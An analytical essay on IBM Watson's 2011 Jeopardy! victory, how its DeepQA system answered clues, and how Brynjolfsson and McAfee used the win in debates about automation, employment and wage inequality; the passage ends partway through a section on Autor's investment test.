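# Brynjolfsson and McAfee on Watson's Jeopardy! win and the automation of knowledge work

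## The 2011 Jeopardy! match and the theory of work it challenged

Watson is a computer system that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the show's history. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both researchers at MIT, used the win as evidence in two books on technology and employment, *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They saw it as a sign that computers had started to do work that requires language and judgment, which employers had until then paid people to do.

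The match could support a claim about the labor market, odd as that is for a quiz show, because economists already had a fairly exact theory of which tasks computers could take over. Playing *Jeopardy!* did not seem to be one of them.

### The task grid and Polanyi's paradox

Economists had long noticed that firms with more computers also employed more graduates, and many concluded that the technology favors skilled workers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that this names the correlation without explaining it. Their own explanation starts from the tasks people do, regardless of job title or education. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them into code. Both kinds can be cognitive or manual, which gives four categories.

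| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Bank teller: computers substitute for the worker | Legal writing: computers complement the worker |
| **Manual** | Repetitive assembly: computers substitute for the worker | Truck driving: little effect either way |

A machine substitutes for workers when it does their task, and complements them when it makes their work more valuable, as when a quick and thorough search of the literature improves a lawyer's research. A task is "routine" if someone can write a program to do it, which has little to do with whether the task is dull or easy. Many people find driving a truck dull, but it is in the right-hand column, with the nonroutine tasks, because nobody in 2003 could write a program to do it.

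The formal version fits on one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R and L_N are routine and nonroutine labor, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The model adds computer capital to routine labor, so a unit of one does the same work as a unit of the other, and the wage for routine work has to fall when computing gets cheaper. Nonroutine labor multiplies the bracketed term, L_R + C, so the more computing a firm buys, the more each hour of nonroutine work produces. All of the model's favorable predictions for lawyers and managers depend on the assumption that computers substitute only for routine labor.

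Autor and colleagues tested the prediction against American job data from 1960 to 1998. Nonroutine interactive work (managing, persuading, selling) rose on average from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the 1960 distribution, while routine cognitive work fell to the 44th. They estimate that the model can explain sixty percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

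They explained the dividing line by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell." Drivers turn left across traffic every day but could not state the full procedure, and parents cannot teach a child to balance on a bicycle through explanation alone. Programmers had to spell out a procedure for a computer to follow it, so tasks that relied on knowledge people could not put into words were left to people. Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox.

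In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) turned the scheme into advice about education and careers. They identified two kinds of work that would pay well in an economy full of computers. The first was "expert thinking", which means solving problems that have no standard solution. The second was "complex communication", which means exchanging a particular interpretation of information when the words are ambiguous and their meaning depends on context. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in the chapter of their 2011 book that appears in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, describe the work better suited to humans as pattern recognition and complex communication.

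That paraphrase is a little unfair on the first count. Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper they adapted from the book, distinguished two kinds of pattern recognition, one of which software already did. At the mortgage company Fannie Mae, statisticians had used a large sample of old loans to estimate how well fourteen items on the application form predicted default. Levy and Murnane call the result an inductive rule, because it was derived from data rather than written down from experience. They kept the term "pure pattern recognition" for tasks that fit neither kind of rule, "at least today", such as writing a legal brief or making the truck driver's left turn. Conversation was hard for a related reason. A telephone system could handle a caller told to state a first and last name, but not one who rambled about a physics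 professor, possibly named Smith.

Levy and Murnane wrote in 2004 that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do, and the 2003 paper qualifies its key sentence with "(yet)". Still, they expected the tasks on the human side to stay there for some time, and they based recommendations for schools on that expectation.

### The game

Three players face a board of thirty clues, in six categories of five, with dollar values that rise down each column. The values double on a second board. The host reads a clue aloud, a light comes on, and the first player to press a hand-held button may respond, in the form of a question ("What is *The Tempest*?"). A correct response adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Anyone who presses before the light comes on is locked out for half a second. Three clues per game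 are "Daily Doubles", which only the player who finds them may answer, after betting money on the response. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, all three players bet in secret on a single clue.

A wrong answer loses the value of the clue, so a player who is right with probability *p* gains on average (2*p* − 1) times that value. Anyone who is right less than half the time therefore loses money on average by answering. Good contestants need to judge how likely they are to be right, as well as know the answers.

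The clues rely heavily on wordplay. In the category Rhyme Time, the response must consist of words that rhyme. For example, the answer to a clue asking for a keepsake from California's capital is "Sacramento memento", a phrase that no reference book is likely to contain. The player has to infer from the category title that the clue has two halves, identify the capital as Sacramento, and try words for a keepsake, such as souvenir and token, until one rhymes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count working out what the clue's writer wants as complex communication. Finding the pieces in a large store of facts and checking which of them fit is pattern recognition.

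Their first label, complex communication, is generous. In Levy and Murnane's book, the term means persuading, explaining and managing, with another person responding, but a *Jeopardy!* clue is one sentence in a fixed format. Most clues are roundabout descriptions of a plain fact. Puzzles like the Sacramento clue are rare. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) puts them at 2 to 3 percent of the total, though they come five at a time, and a player who misses a whole category often loses the game.

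### How Watson worked out an answer

David Ferrucci led the IBM project, and that 2010 paper is the team's technical account of its method, DeepQA. Before any game, the team loaded the system with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works, then added passages from related web pages. The system had no web access during play. It received clues as text, according to the teaching slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Man vs. Machine*.

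The software first analyzes the clue by parsing its grammar and looking for the word that indicates the type of answer. In a clue about a chess maneuver from the 1500s, that word is "maneuver", and the answer is castling. The program also breaks compound clues apart. For "It's where Pele stores his ball", it must get "soccer" from one half and a list like cabinet, drawer and locker from the other, then choose "soccer locker" because the words rhyme. The team could not rely on ready-made lists of rivers and presidents, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different answer types. Looking the answer up directly in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

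Next, several search engines scan the stored text, and the program extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results, including titles, names and other snippets. Quantity matters more than quality at this stage, because a correct answer that the searches miss can't be recovered later. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. A quick filter then cuts the list to roughly 100.

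Watson then searches again for each remaining candidate answer, adding the candidate to the search terms to find passages that support it. Eric Brown, an IBM research manager, estimated perhaps 20 pieces of evidence per candidate in the interview that WBUR reprints with the chapter. More than 50 scoring programs then assess the evidence. With 100 candidates, 20 passages for each and 50 scorers, one clue would produce 100,000 scores, in line with the totals that Ferrucci and colleagues mention.

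They illustrate scoring with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." One search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words cannot distinguish Ford from Nixon, but one that compares who did what to whom gives Nixon the higher score. A third kind checks dates and rules out Thoreau as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, because he was born in 1817.

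Watson's last step was to combine the scores. To decide how much each should count, IBM's team ran the system on old clues with known answers and had a machine-learning program, rather than a person, find the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Watson then ranked the possible answers, gave each a confidence, and buzzed only when its confidence was high enough for the state of the game. A wrong answer could still rank above the right one. eWeek reported that on one Daily Double in the match, about a 1959 book, Watson gave "Dorothy Parker" at 14 percent confidence, while the correct answer, "Elements of Style," had 10 percent.

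Those learned weights closely resemble the Fannie Mae mortgage formula. IBM's engineers never discovered how a champion reads a clue, so Polanyi's paradox still applies to human champions. The engineers instead used an inductive rule. Levy and Murnane's scheme already had a column for such rules, but the two economists had not put ordinary English on any subject in it.

DeepQA could not hold a general conversation or write an essay. Its answers were names and short phrases that it lifted from text or joined together by a set procedure. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions from the host. Watson also could not hear its opponents, so when Jennings wrongly answered "the '20s" in the first game, Watson buzzed in and offered the 1920s again. The system also needed adapting to new material. On a standard set of research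 questions known as TREC, Ferrucci and colleagues measured 51 percent accuracy in 2010 before they adapted it to the new questions and 67 percent afterward. That was a respectable transfer, but both sets consisted of short factual questions.

### The match and the buzzer

IBM tracked progress by setting the confidence threshold so that the system attempted 70 percent of clues, then measuring the share of those it got right. That share rose from about 15 percent in December 2006 to 70 percent by the end of 2008, but a single processor needed two hours per clue. The engineers spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds. By November 2010 Watson was right about 85 percent of the time, against about 90 percent for Jennings. At those rates, the 2006 system would have lost an average of $700 on each $1,000 clue it attempted, and the 2010 system would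 have gained $700.

The contestants recorded the match on January 14, 2011, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, with Ferrucci in the audience (Ferrucci 2013). The two games aired over three evenings, and PBS NewsHour's *Watson Wins* (2011) covered the last of them on February 16. In the first game, Watson buzzed in first 43 times and answered 38 of those clues correctly. According to Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2*, it finished that game with $35,734 to its two human opponents' $10,400 and $4,800, despite answering "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Watson won $77,147 over the two games, more than three times what either man won, including $17,973 from its bet on the last clue, whose answer was Bram Stoker. Jennings also got that clue right, and wrote under his answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords".

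Watson's speed on the buzzer probably accounted for a good deal of its win. The human players watched for a light, which takes a person a few tenths of a second to register. Watson received an electronic signal and could press within about eight milliseconds. The show's staff had insisted that it push a real button, so IBM fitted a mechanical finger, which was still faster than a human thumb. Jennings and Rutter could buzz first by guessing when the light would come on, but guessing too early locked them out for half a second. Otherwise, they could buzz first only when Watson had low confidence in its answer or was still computing.

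The accuracy figures also suggest that Watson won because it was the quickest to buzz in, since all three players knew most of the answers. In his 74-game winning streak, Jennings took 62 percent of the clues on average and got 92 percent of them right. In the first game, Watson took 43 of the 60 clues, or 72 percent, and got 88 percent right. Watson was slightly less accurate than Jennings had been during his streak, but it answered a larger share of the clues, against much stronger opponents.

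Speed would not have helped the 2006 system, though, because it would have lost too much money on wrong answers. Even in 2010, speed did not guarantee a win. Watson was then losing about a third of its practice games against former contestants, whose reflexes were presumably no better than Jennings's. One of them, whose account appears in McKinsey's *Changing the game*, beat Watson in all three of their games, helped by very large bets and by Daily Doubles, which contestants answer without racing for the button.

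## What the two books argued from the match, 2011 to 2014

Brynjolfsson and McAfee published *Race Against the Machine* in October 2011, eight months after the match. They wanted to explain why American companies had resumed buying equipment after the recession but not hiring. Some economists blamed an ordinary slump, and others a long decline in the supply of powerful new ideas. In a summary of the book published under the same title, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) replied that technology had sped up so much that it had "left a lot of people behind". They used Watson as part of their evidence that technology was speeding up.

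### The argument in six steps

The chapter that WBUR reprinted contains the core of the case.

1. In 2004 Levy and Murnane judged that computers would not soon master pattern recognition, as in driving through traffic, or complex communication.
2. In October 2010 Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 miles with minor help from the person at the wheel. The cars showed pattern recognition.
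3. In January 2011 the translation company Lionbridge announced pilot customers for GeoFluent, a program that translates online chat messages instantly. GeoFluent showed complex communication.
4. In February 2011 Watson combined the two abilities and beat the best human players.
5. These advances surprised people because computing power doubles at a steady pace, and people underestimate what repeated doubling adds up to. More surprises will follow.
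6. Computers are a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity: they spread through most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The effects will therefore reach "virtually every task, job, and industry".

The evidence on driverless cars was weaker than Brynjolfsson and McAfee's verdict that engineers had "largely" met the challenge suggested. The cars drove about one mile in 140 without any help, and Google kept a person in the driver's seat throughout. Still, the progress since 2004 was remarkable. That year, the American defense research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, which presents Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument to managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the best entrant failed less than eight miles into the 142-mile route.

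GeoFluent had an easier job than the term "complex communication" suggests. One technology company tried it on chats about its own products, between Chinese and Spanish customers and English-speaking staff. Lionbridge had improved the software with its store of past translations, which helped most with this kind of conversation. About 90 percent of the people involved said the translations were clear enough to act on. That made the software good enough for a help desk, but far short of what persuading or managing people requires. IBM's research laboratory had developed the underlying software, so two of the three examples came from that laboratory.

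Computers are plainly a general purpose technology, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee call them "directly relevant" to the 60 percent of the labor force who process information, and increasingly to the other 40 percent. But a technology can be relevant to a job because it replaces the worker or because it complements them. Electricity reached almost every workplace without taking over most of the work there. The general purpose argument supports a forecast that computers will change most jobs, but it doesn't show how many of those jobs will disappear.

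### The second half of the chessboard

Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained the surprise with a story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares, the total is about 4 billion grains, roughly the harvest of one large field. After all 64 squares, it is 2^64 − 1, or about 18 quintillion, a pile bigger than Mount Everest. In Kurzweil's telling, the trouble starts in the second half of the board.

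Brynjolfsson and McAfee then estimated when business computing had reached that point. They started in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis added information technology as a category of business investment. They assumed a doubling time of 18 months, the usual figure for Moore's Law, which describes the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, which put the date at 2006. By this estimate, Google's car, GeoFluent and Watson would be among the first products of the second half.

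The authors admit that nobody can answer the question precisely, and call theirs a "reasonable estimate". It is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time for 32 doublings | Second half begins |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 years | 1990 |
| 18 months | 48 years | 2006 |
| 24 months | 64 years | 2022 |

Each month added to the doubling time delays the start of the second half by two years and eight months. None of the three doubling times, 12, 18 and 24 months, is unusual. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed a 12-month doubling in 1965 and changed his forecast to two years in 1975. At 12 months, the second half began two decades before Watson's win. At 24 months, the match took place well inside the first half, and the estimate no longer explains Watson's win. Changing the starting year also changes the result. Counting from Moore's 1965 article,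 with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 18 months, moves the start of the second half to 2013.

Counting software improvements changes the answer again. The chapter cites the computer scientist Martin Grötschel, who found that computers solved a standard optimization problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Together, these gains equal a doubling about every seven months, which would put the start of the second half around 1977, too early to be the year computers began to astonish employers.

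A more basic problem is that square 33 is not special. It holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, but so does every square on the board. The halfway mark depends on the size of the board, and on the 100-square board used for international draughts it would fall after 50 doublings, in 2033. Brynjolfsson and McAfee may not have put much weight on the date, since their 2012 summary kept the rice but dropped the calculation. Their warning about forecasting is still sound. Anyone who expects the next ten years of computing to add about as much power as the last ten will guess far too low.

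Computing power is also a poor guide to ability. Watson's accuracy rose more than fourfold between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, while hardware, at the rate Brynjolfsson and McAfee use, became about two and a half times as fast. IBM's engineers got most of that improvement from better software, and only then added processors to make Watson faster. The steady doubling of computing power made the final machine affordable, but no one in 2006 could have predicted from it that a quiz champion was four years away.

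### Lawyers, doctors and quiz contestants

The books contain few forecasts with both a date and a number. The most exact figure concerns discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side searches its files for relevant documents. Citing a March 2011 *New York Times* article by John Markoff, the authors report an estimate that software could let one lawyer do the work of 500.

They do not say whose estimate it was. Markoff's article, which China Daily (2011) reprinted, attributes it to Mike Lynch, the founder of Autonomy, which sold such software. Lynch thought the newest programs could halve the number of lawyers again. Herbert Roitblat, of the consulting firm OrcaTec, pointed out in the same article that somebody still has to read the documents the software selects.

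Markoff's own examples suggest a large saving, though a smaller one than Lynch's. In a 1978 case quoted in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011), five television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents, or about 37 cents each. In January 2011, Blackstone Discovery helped analyze 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000, or under 7 cents each. Consumer prices more than tripled between the two cases, so the real cost per document fell about twentyfold. Lynch was counting lawyers rather than dollars, and the two cases may have differed in difficulty, but his factor of 500 is still far larger.

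The article's evidence on quality is also flawed. Bill Herr, a former lawyer at a chemical company, ran the software over his colleagues' old work and found that they had been only 60 percent accurate, "slightly better than a coin toss". Herr used the software to judge his colleagues' accuracy, so the result shows how often the two disagreed but not which was right.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reported that IBM was adapting Watson to medical diagnosis with Columbia University Medical Center and the University of Maryland School of Medicine, and had a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance. Brynjolfsson went further in McKinsey's *Charting technology's new directions*, an interview from between the two books, where he described Watson as already at work in call centers, medical diagnosis, and legal and financial advice. He also foresaw machines answering open-ended questions from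 large collections of data in a way that "not just matches but exceeds human capabilities", with effects on "a lot of jobs". He expected the technologies on his list, including "Dr. Watson", to have bigger effects "in the next five or ten years", which means by the early 2020s.

The most quoted forecast came from Jennings, who described himself and Rutter in a Slate essay as the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new "thinking" machines, and was sure that quiz contestant would not be the last job to go. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the passage in *The Second Machine Age*. It is a good joke but an awkward example, because *Jeopardy!* went straight back to human contestants. Viewers still wanted to watch people play, even though a machine could play better.

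### What changed in the second book

Brynjolfsson and McAfee made bolder claims in 2014. Their first book had treated Watson as evidence that computers were starting to do things only people could do before. *The Second Machine Age* describes "thinking machines" as available now and counts *Jeopardy!*-champion computers among the "warm-up acts" for what is coming, which makes Watson an early and fairly modest example of a new era.

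Brynjolfsson and McAfee compared that era to that of the steam engine. Brynjolfsson told PBS that output per person had grown by less than 0.2 percent a year for thousands of years, and by about 2 percent a year after the Industrial Revolution. Income takes about 350 years to double at 0.2 percent and about 35 years at 2 percent. In *Are robots outsmarting us?*, the text of that interview, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) expected technologies that "augment, automate all sorts of cognitive tasks" to have an effect at least as big. In the televised version, PBS News Hour's *Second machine age will require human creativity*, Brynjolfsson included self-driving cars and the *Jeopardy!* computer among these technologies.

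McAfee's examples had hardly changed since 2011. He said that people had always needed a human to drive a vehicle, understand a foreign text, or listen to a spoken question and answer it, and after each example he added "Not anymore." But the claims about them had grown. The first book granted that people "still hold the high ground" in pattern recognition and complex communication.

### Where people still led, and what to do about it

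The first book lists more limits on machines than its reputation suggests. Experienced doctors notice when a patient is holding something back. Good therapists, managers and salespeople influence others in ways that no program could match. Robots fell down stairs, so gardeners and restaurant busboys were safe for the time being. Computers could not write good songs or novels, or come up with good business ideas. They were also "lousy general problem solvers". IBM's engineers could not carry over what their machines had learned from chess to *Jeopardy!* without redesigning and reprogramming them.

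Brynjolfsson and McAfee dropped some of this caution when they condensed the book. In their 2012 summary, they wrote that people hold the high ground "in the physical domain", but the sentence no longer includes a human lead in pattern recognition and communication. A manager who read only the summary would have read a stronger claim than the book made.

Because of the limits they saw in machines, Brynjolfsson and McAfee urged people to work with machines as partners instead of competing against them. They asked entrepreneurs to invent businesses that combine cheap technology with the skills of ordinary workers, and schools to teach leadership, teamwork and creativity. Chapter 12 of *The Second Machine Age* gives individuals advice based on the same idea. In the McKinsey interview, Brynjolfsson illustrated the idea with chess, saying that a team of people and computers could beat both the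 best human and the best computer.

That illustration works only while the human partner adds something. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's theory of steady doubling does not rule out a program so good that human suggestions make its moves worse. Their case for racing with machines depends on machines keeping weak spots that, by their own argument for taking Watson seriously, tend to disappear.

The career advice shows the same tension. In 2011 Brynjolfsson and McAfee used retail as evidence that machines were taking over complex communication. Sales jobs per million dollars of American output had fallen from 2.08 in 1995 to 1.79 in 2002, and kiosks were replacing clerks. In 2014 Brynjolfsson told PBS News Hour that there was "an explosion of opportunities" in work with other people, and the first example was salespeople. Perhaps he meant a kind of selling that machines can't do, but a student choosing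 a career would have needed to know which kind he meant.

### From one success to the labor market

Watson's win refutes the claim that computers cannot answer questions full of puns and allusions, because one counterexample is enough. But an employer deciding whether to replace someone needs to know more than that.

Fortune's *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* (2011), published during the week of the match, offers the best argument that Watson's narrow range matters less than it seems, which is that nearly all jobs are highly specialized too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine must be able to do everything before it can threaten jobs. But even a specialized job usually involves many different tasks. A lawyer who reviews documents, for example, also interviews witnesses and calms clients. IBM had spent about four years preparing Watson for one quiz show. If every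 occupation needed a comparable effort, the pace of automation would be limited by how quickly IBM's engineers could work, however fast the chips were.

The accuracy a system needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do. The break-even accuracy on *Jeopardy!* is 50 percent, but if a mistake does *k* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, it is *k*/(*k* + 1). Watson's 85 percent is worthwhile only if *k* is less than about 5.7. That accuracy may be enough for a call center. A missed cancer does far more harm, so a diagnostic system would need either much higher accuracy or a doctor checking its work.

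Brynjolfsson and McAfee's chessboard argument is strongest on cost. Jennings wrote that Watson had 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of reference works. If computing power doubles every 18 months for the same price, it becomes about a hundred times cheaper in ten years. The computing power that filled a room in 2011 would then cost about as much in 2021 as thirty of those cores did in 2011. An employer deterred only by the price of the hardware would not have had to wait long.

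Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own theory implies that adoption is slower. A general purpose technology pays off after companies reorganize around it, retrain people and invent new products. They expected the computer revolution to "take decades to fully play out", as the steam and electrical revolutions had. Playing Jeopardy! required no reorganization beyond adding a mechanical finger to press the buzzer.

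Brynjolfsson and McAfee's best answer to these objections is that they never argued from the match alone. Within five months, Google, Lionbridge and IBM had each shown a machine doing something that careful economists had classed as human work seven years earlier. A skeptic could explain away any one of these examples, but together they suggest that the boundary between human and machine work was moving. Brynjolfsson and McAfee did pick successes, and both language examples used IBM technology. But they also listed failures, including robots' trouble with stairs, so their selection was less one-sided than it might have been.

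A trend of this kind is decent evidence that more tasks will follow, but it gives little indication of which tasks, in what order, or how soon. McAfee acknowledged to PBS in 2014 that nobody knew exactly how quickly machines would advance into human territory, though "it's not going to happen next year." When the interviewer asked whether workers still had some time, he answered that they had "at least a little".

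## The dispute among economists, 2011 to 2015

Martin Ford, a writer on automation, connected Watson with office jobs before Brynjolfsson and McAfee did, in *Fortune* on February 15, 2011, the second evening of the match. He pointed out that once a machine has learned a task, its owner can copy the skill quickly and easily, and he complained that few if any economists would admit that high unemployment might become normal. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, raised part of the same concern in "Degrees and Dollars", his *New York Times* column of March 6. He used the legal-search software from Markoff's article to argue that computers were reducing demand for some highly educated workers, so sending more people to college would not bring back the middle class.

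The book did lead to a public discussion with the economists it had challenged. On October 31, 2011, MIT's Center for Digital Business, which Brynjolfsson directed, held a symposium named after the book. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who described the day on his blog, sat on a panel with David Autor and Frank Levy, two of the three economists who devised the task grid. Brynjolfsson chaired the panel. Later that day, at Harvard, Watson played an exhibition game against three students from Harvard Business School and three from MIT's Sloan School of Management. Watson won, and the Harvard team came a close second.

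The panel agreed that workers would need much more education, the remedy Krugman had doubted. Wladawsky-Berger, who was on stage, went through the grid cell by cell and put Watson among the tools that help experts. He saw no reason to give up the grid because of Watson, and he thought computers could not replace people in nonroutine mental work "for the foreseeable future".

In February 2014, the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists about automation. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor 2014) reports that 88 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 percent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated, and only 28 percent disagreed. Autor, a member of the panel, called the results "stunning". Nobody had asked the same questions ten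 years earlier, so the poll cannot show that the books changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that economists took the warning about wages more seriously than the warning about jobs.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

The best-known number in the debate comes from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerization. They cite *Race Against the Machine* at least nine times, mostly for the premise that computers are no longer confined to routine tasks, but nothing in their calculation comes from the book. They also repeat its contrast between Levy and Murnane's left-turn example and Google's self-driving Priuses. They mention Watson once, as a tool for cancer doctors in New York, and never mention the Jeopardy! match.

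Frey and Osborne kept the formula from the 2003 task model but divided labor into "susceptible" and not susceptible to automation, instead of routine and nonroutine. They counted three kinds of work as not susceptible: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on social intelligence. They argued that engineers could already automate almost anything else, given enough data.

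To estimate the percentage of jobs at high risk of automation, Frey and Osborne met with machine-learning researchers and read the US Labor Department's descriptions of 70 occupations. They marked an occupation 1 if existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Then they took nine ratings from the same database, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion a job requires, and trained a statistical program to predict the marks from the ratings. They used the program to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and called anything above 0.7 high risk. Those occupations accounted for 47 percent of the 138 million jobs in the data, or about 65 million.

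Frey and Osborne checked the program by training it on half of the marked occupations and testing it on the rest. Given one occupation marked 1 and one marked 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This showed that the program reproduced the researchers' own opinions well. If they were too optimistic about machines, its estimates were too high as well. The data contain no case of a machine taking over an occupation. Frey and Osborne were open about most of this. They declined to predict how many jobs would disappear, and said only that the high-risk ones could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two".

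Frey and Osborne's results fit poorly with the conclusions Brynjolfsson and McAfee drew from Watson. In MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), McAfee said that technology was affecting even relatively skilled work in education, medicine and law. Frey and Osborne put lawyers and most jobs in education, health care and management at low risk of automation, but not paralegals. They had borrowed the premise that machines were entering mental work, yet they estimated that the risk falls as pay and schooling rise.

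### The great decoupling

Watson and the Google car showed what machines could do. To argue that machines were already hurting workers, Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on a chart of American productivity (output per hour of work) and total employment since the Second World War. As MIT Technology Review describes it, the two lines rise together for decades until 2000, when employment stalls while productivity keeps climbing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the "great decoupling", and Brynjolfsson said he was confident that technology was behind both the productivity growth and the stalled employment.

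The other half of the claim concerns income. Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman (2015), in *The Great Decoupling*, that the median American household earned less, after inflation, than in 1998. But median income had begun to falter in the 1980s, and job growth only after 2000. The term "great decoupling" therefore refers to two gaps that opened almost twenty years apart, and anyone who attributes both to a single cause needs to explain the delay.

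Critics also disputed when the employment gap began. After Brynjolfsson and McAfee made their case in the *New York Times* in December 2012, the Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines* replied that the gap had been widening for more than 30 years. Pielke (2012) quotes its alternative explanation, a long change in the composition of the economy. Whoever draws a chart of such a gap partly determines how it looks, because two series in different units can seem to move together or apart depending on the year in which they are made to meet.

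The reply in the Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s* is more exact. The institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, started from an identity:

growth in hours worked = growth in output − growth in productivity

In the late 1990s productivity grew by 2.4 percent a year and hours worked by 1.9 percent, so output must have grown by about 4.3 percent a year. Between 2000 and 2007 productivity grew more slowly, yet output grew hardly faster than productivity, and hours rose by only 0.3 percent a year. The institute blamed the collapse of two bubbles, in technology stocks and then in housing, and governments that did too little to restore demand.

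These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that fast productivity growth must reduce employment. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the identity holds whatever slowed output. Technology itself could weaken demand if machines shift income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners, who save more of it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already conceded in their 2011 introduction, in a line the institute quotes, that sluggish demand was "in large part to blame" for the lack of jobs, though they thought deeper trends were also at work.

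Brynjolfsson also pointed out that American job growth was weak even in the expansion of the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis, and that inequality had grown in Sweden, Finland and Germany, whose labor policies differ a good deal from America's. This suggested a common cause, which he thought was technology. Trade is another candidate, since Chinese exports reached all of those countries. Brynjolfsson himself cited an estimate by Autor and two colleagues that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which fits a break around 2000 much better than Watson does, since IBM had not started building Watson by then. Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, told MIT Technology Review that "no one really knows" what had slowed job creation.

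### Whether job shifts explain unequal pay

Some economists blamed policy, and they mainly disputed Autor's account of the labor market, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee had used as support. Autor argued that computers cause job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow at the expense of those in between. These middle-paid jobs, in sales, office work, production and machine operation, fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012.

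Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, denied that this shift explains unequal pay. According to a summary by the Center for Economic and Policy Research, where Schmitt worked, jobs at the top had been growing and jobs in the middle shrinking, relative to the rest, almost continuously since the 1950s. Pay nevertheless rose quickly for nearly everyone until the 1970s, and became much more unequal only after that. Since the trend in jobs did not change when pay became more unequal, it cannot easily explain the rise in inequality.

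The critics argued in the Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s?* that the theory's failure after 2000 supported their view that policy was driving inequality. Autor himself lists weaker unions, a less effective minimum wage and changes in taxes among the other influences. A colleague of the critics wrote in Common Dreams (2013) that the technology story comforts elites because it presents inequality as something that happened rather than something they did. Perhaps it does, but the technology explanation could still be true.

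The argument about timing is good, but it overlooks the supply of graduates. Steadily rising demand for graduates need not widen the pay gap as long as colleges produce them fast enough. If that supply slows, the same rise in demand starts to push up graduates' pay. Even if shifts in the mix of jobs did not widen the pay gap, it would take separate evidence to show that policy did.

Autor called most of the critique "extremely careful", but thought its adjusted figures for low-wage service jobs looked anomalous. He left readers to decide whether job shifts help to explain wage inequality. Mishel then claimed that Autor had come to agree with him. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Autor's 2014 paper had found no polarization in the 2000s. That is half right, because Autor found that the best-paid fifth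 of occupations stopped gaining ground between 1999 and 2007, but also that low-paid jobs kept growing and middle-paid jobs kept shrinking.

### The investment test

The stall in the best-paid occupations looked like possible support for Brynjolfsson and McAfee, because it is roughly what one would expect if computers had begun to do professionals' work. In the paper, which he wrote for a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2014, Autor tested that explanation against what companies were buying.

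He reasoned that if computers had suddenly become able to replace expensive professionals, firms should have rushed to buy them. American investment in information-processing equipment and software rose from about half a percent of GDP in 1950 to almost 5 percent in 2000, then fell by a percentage point in two years. In early 2014 it was 3.5 percent, a level last seen in 1995.

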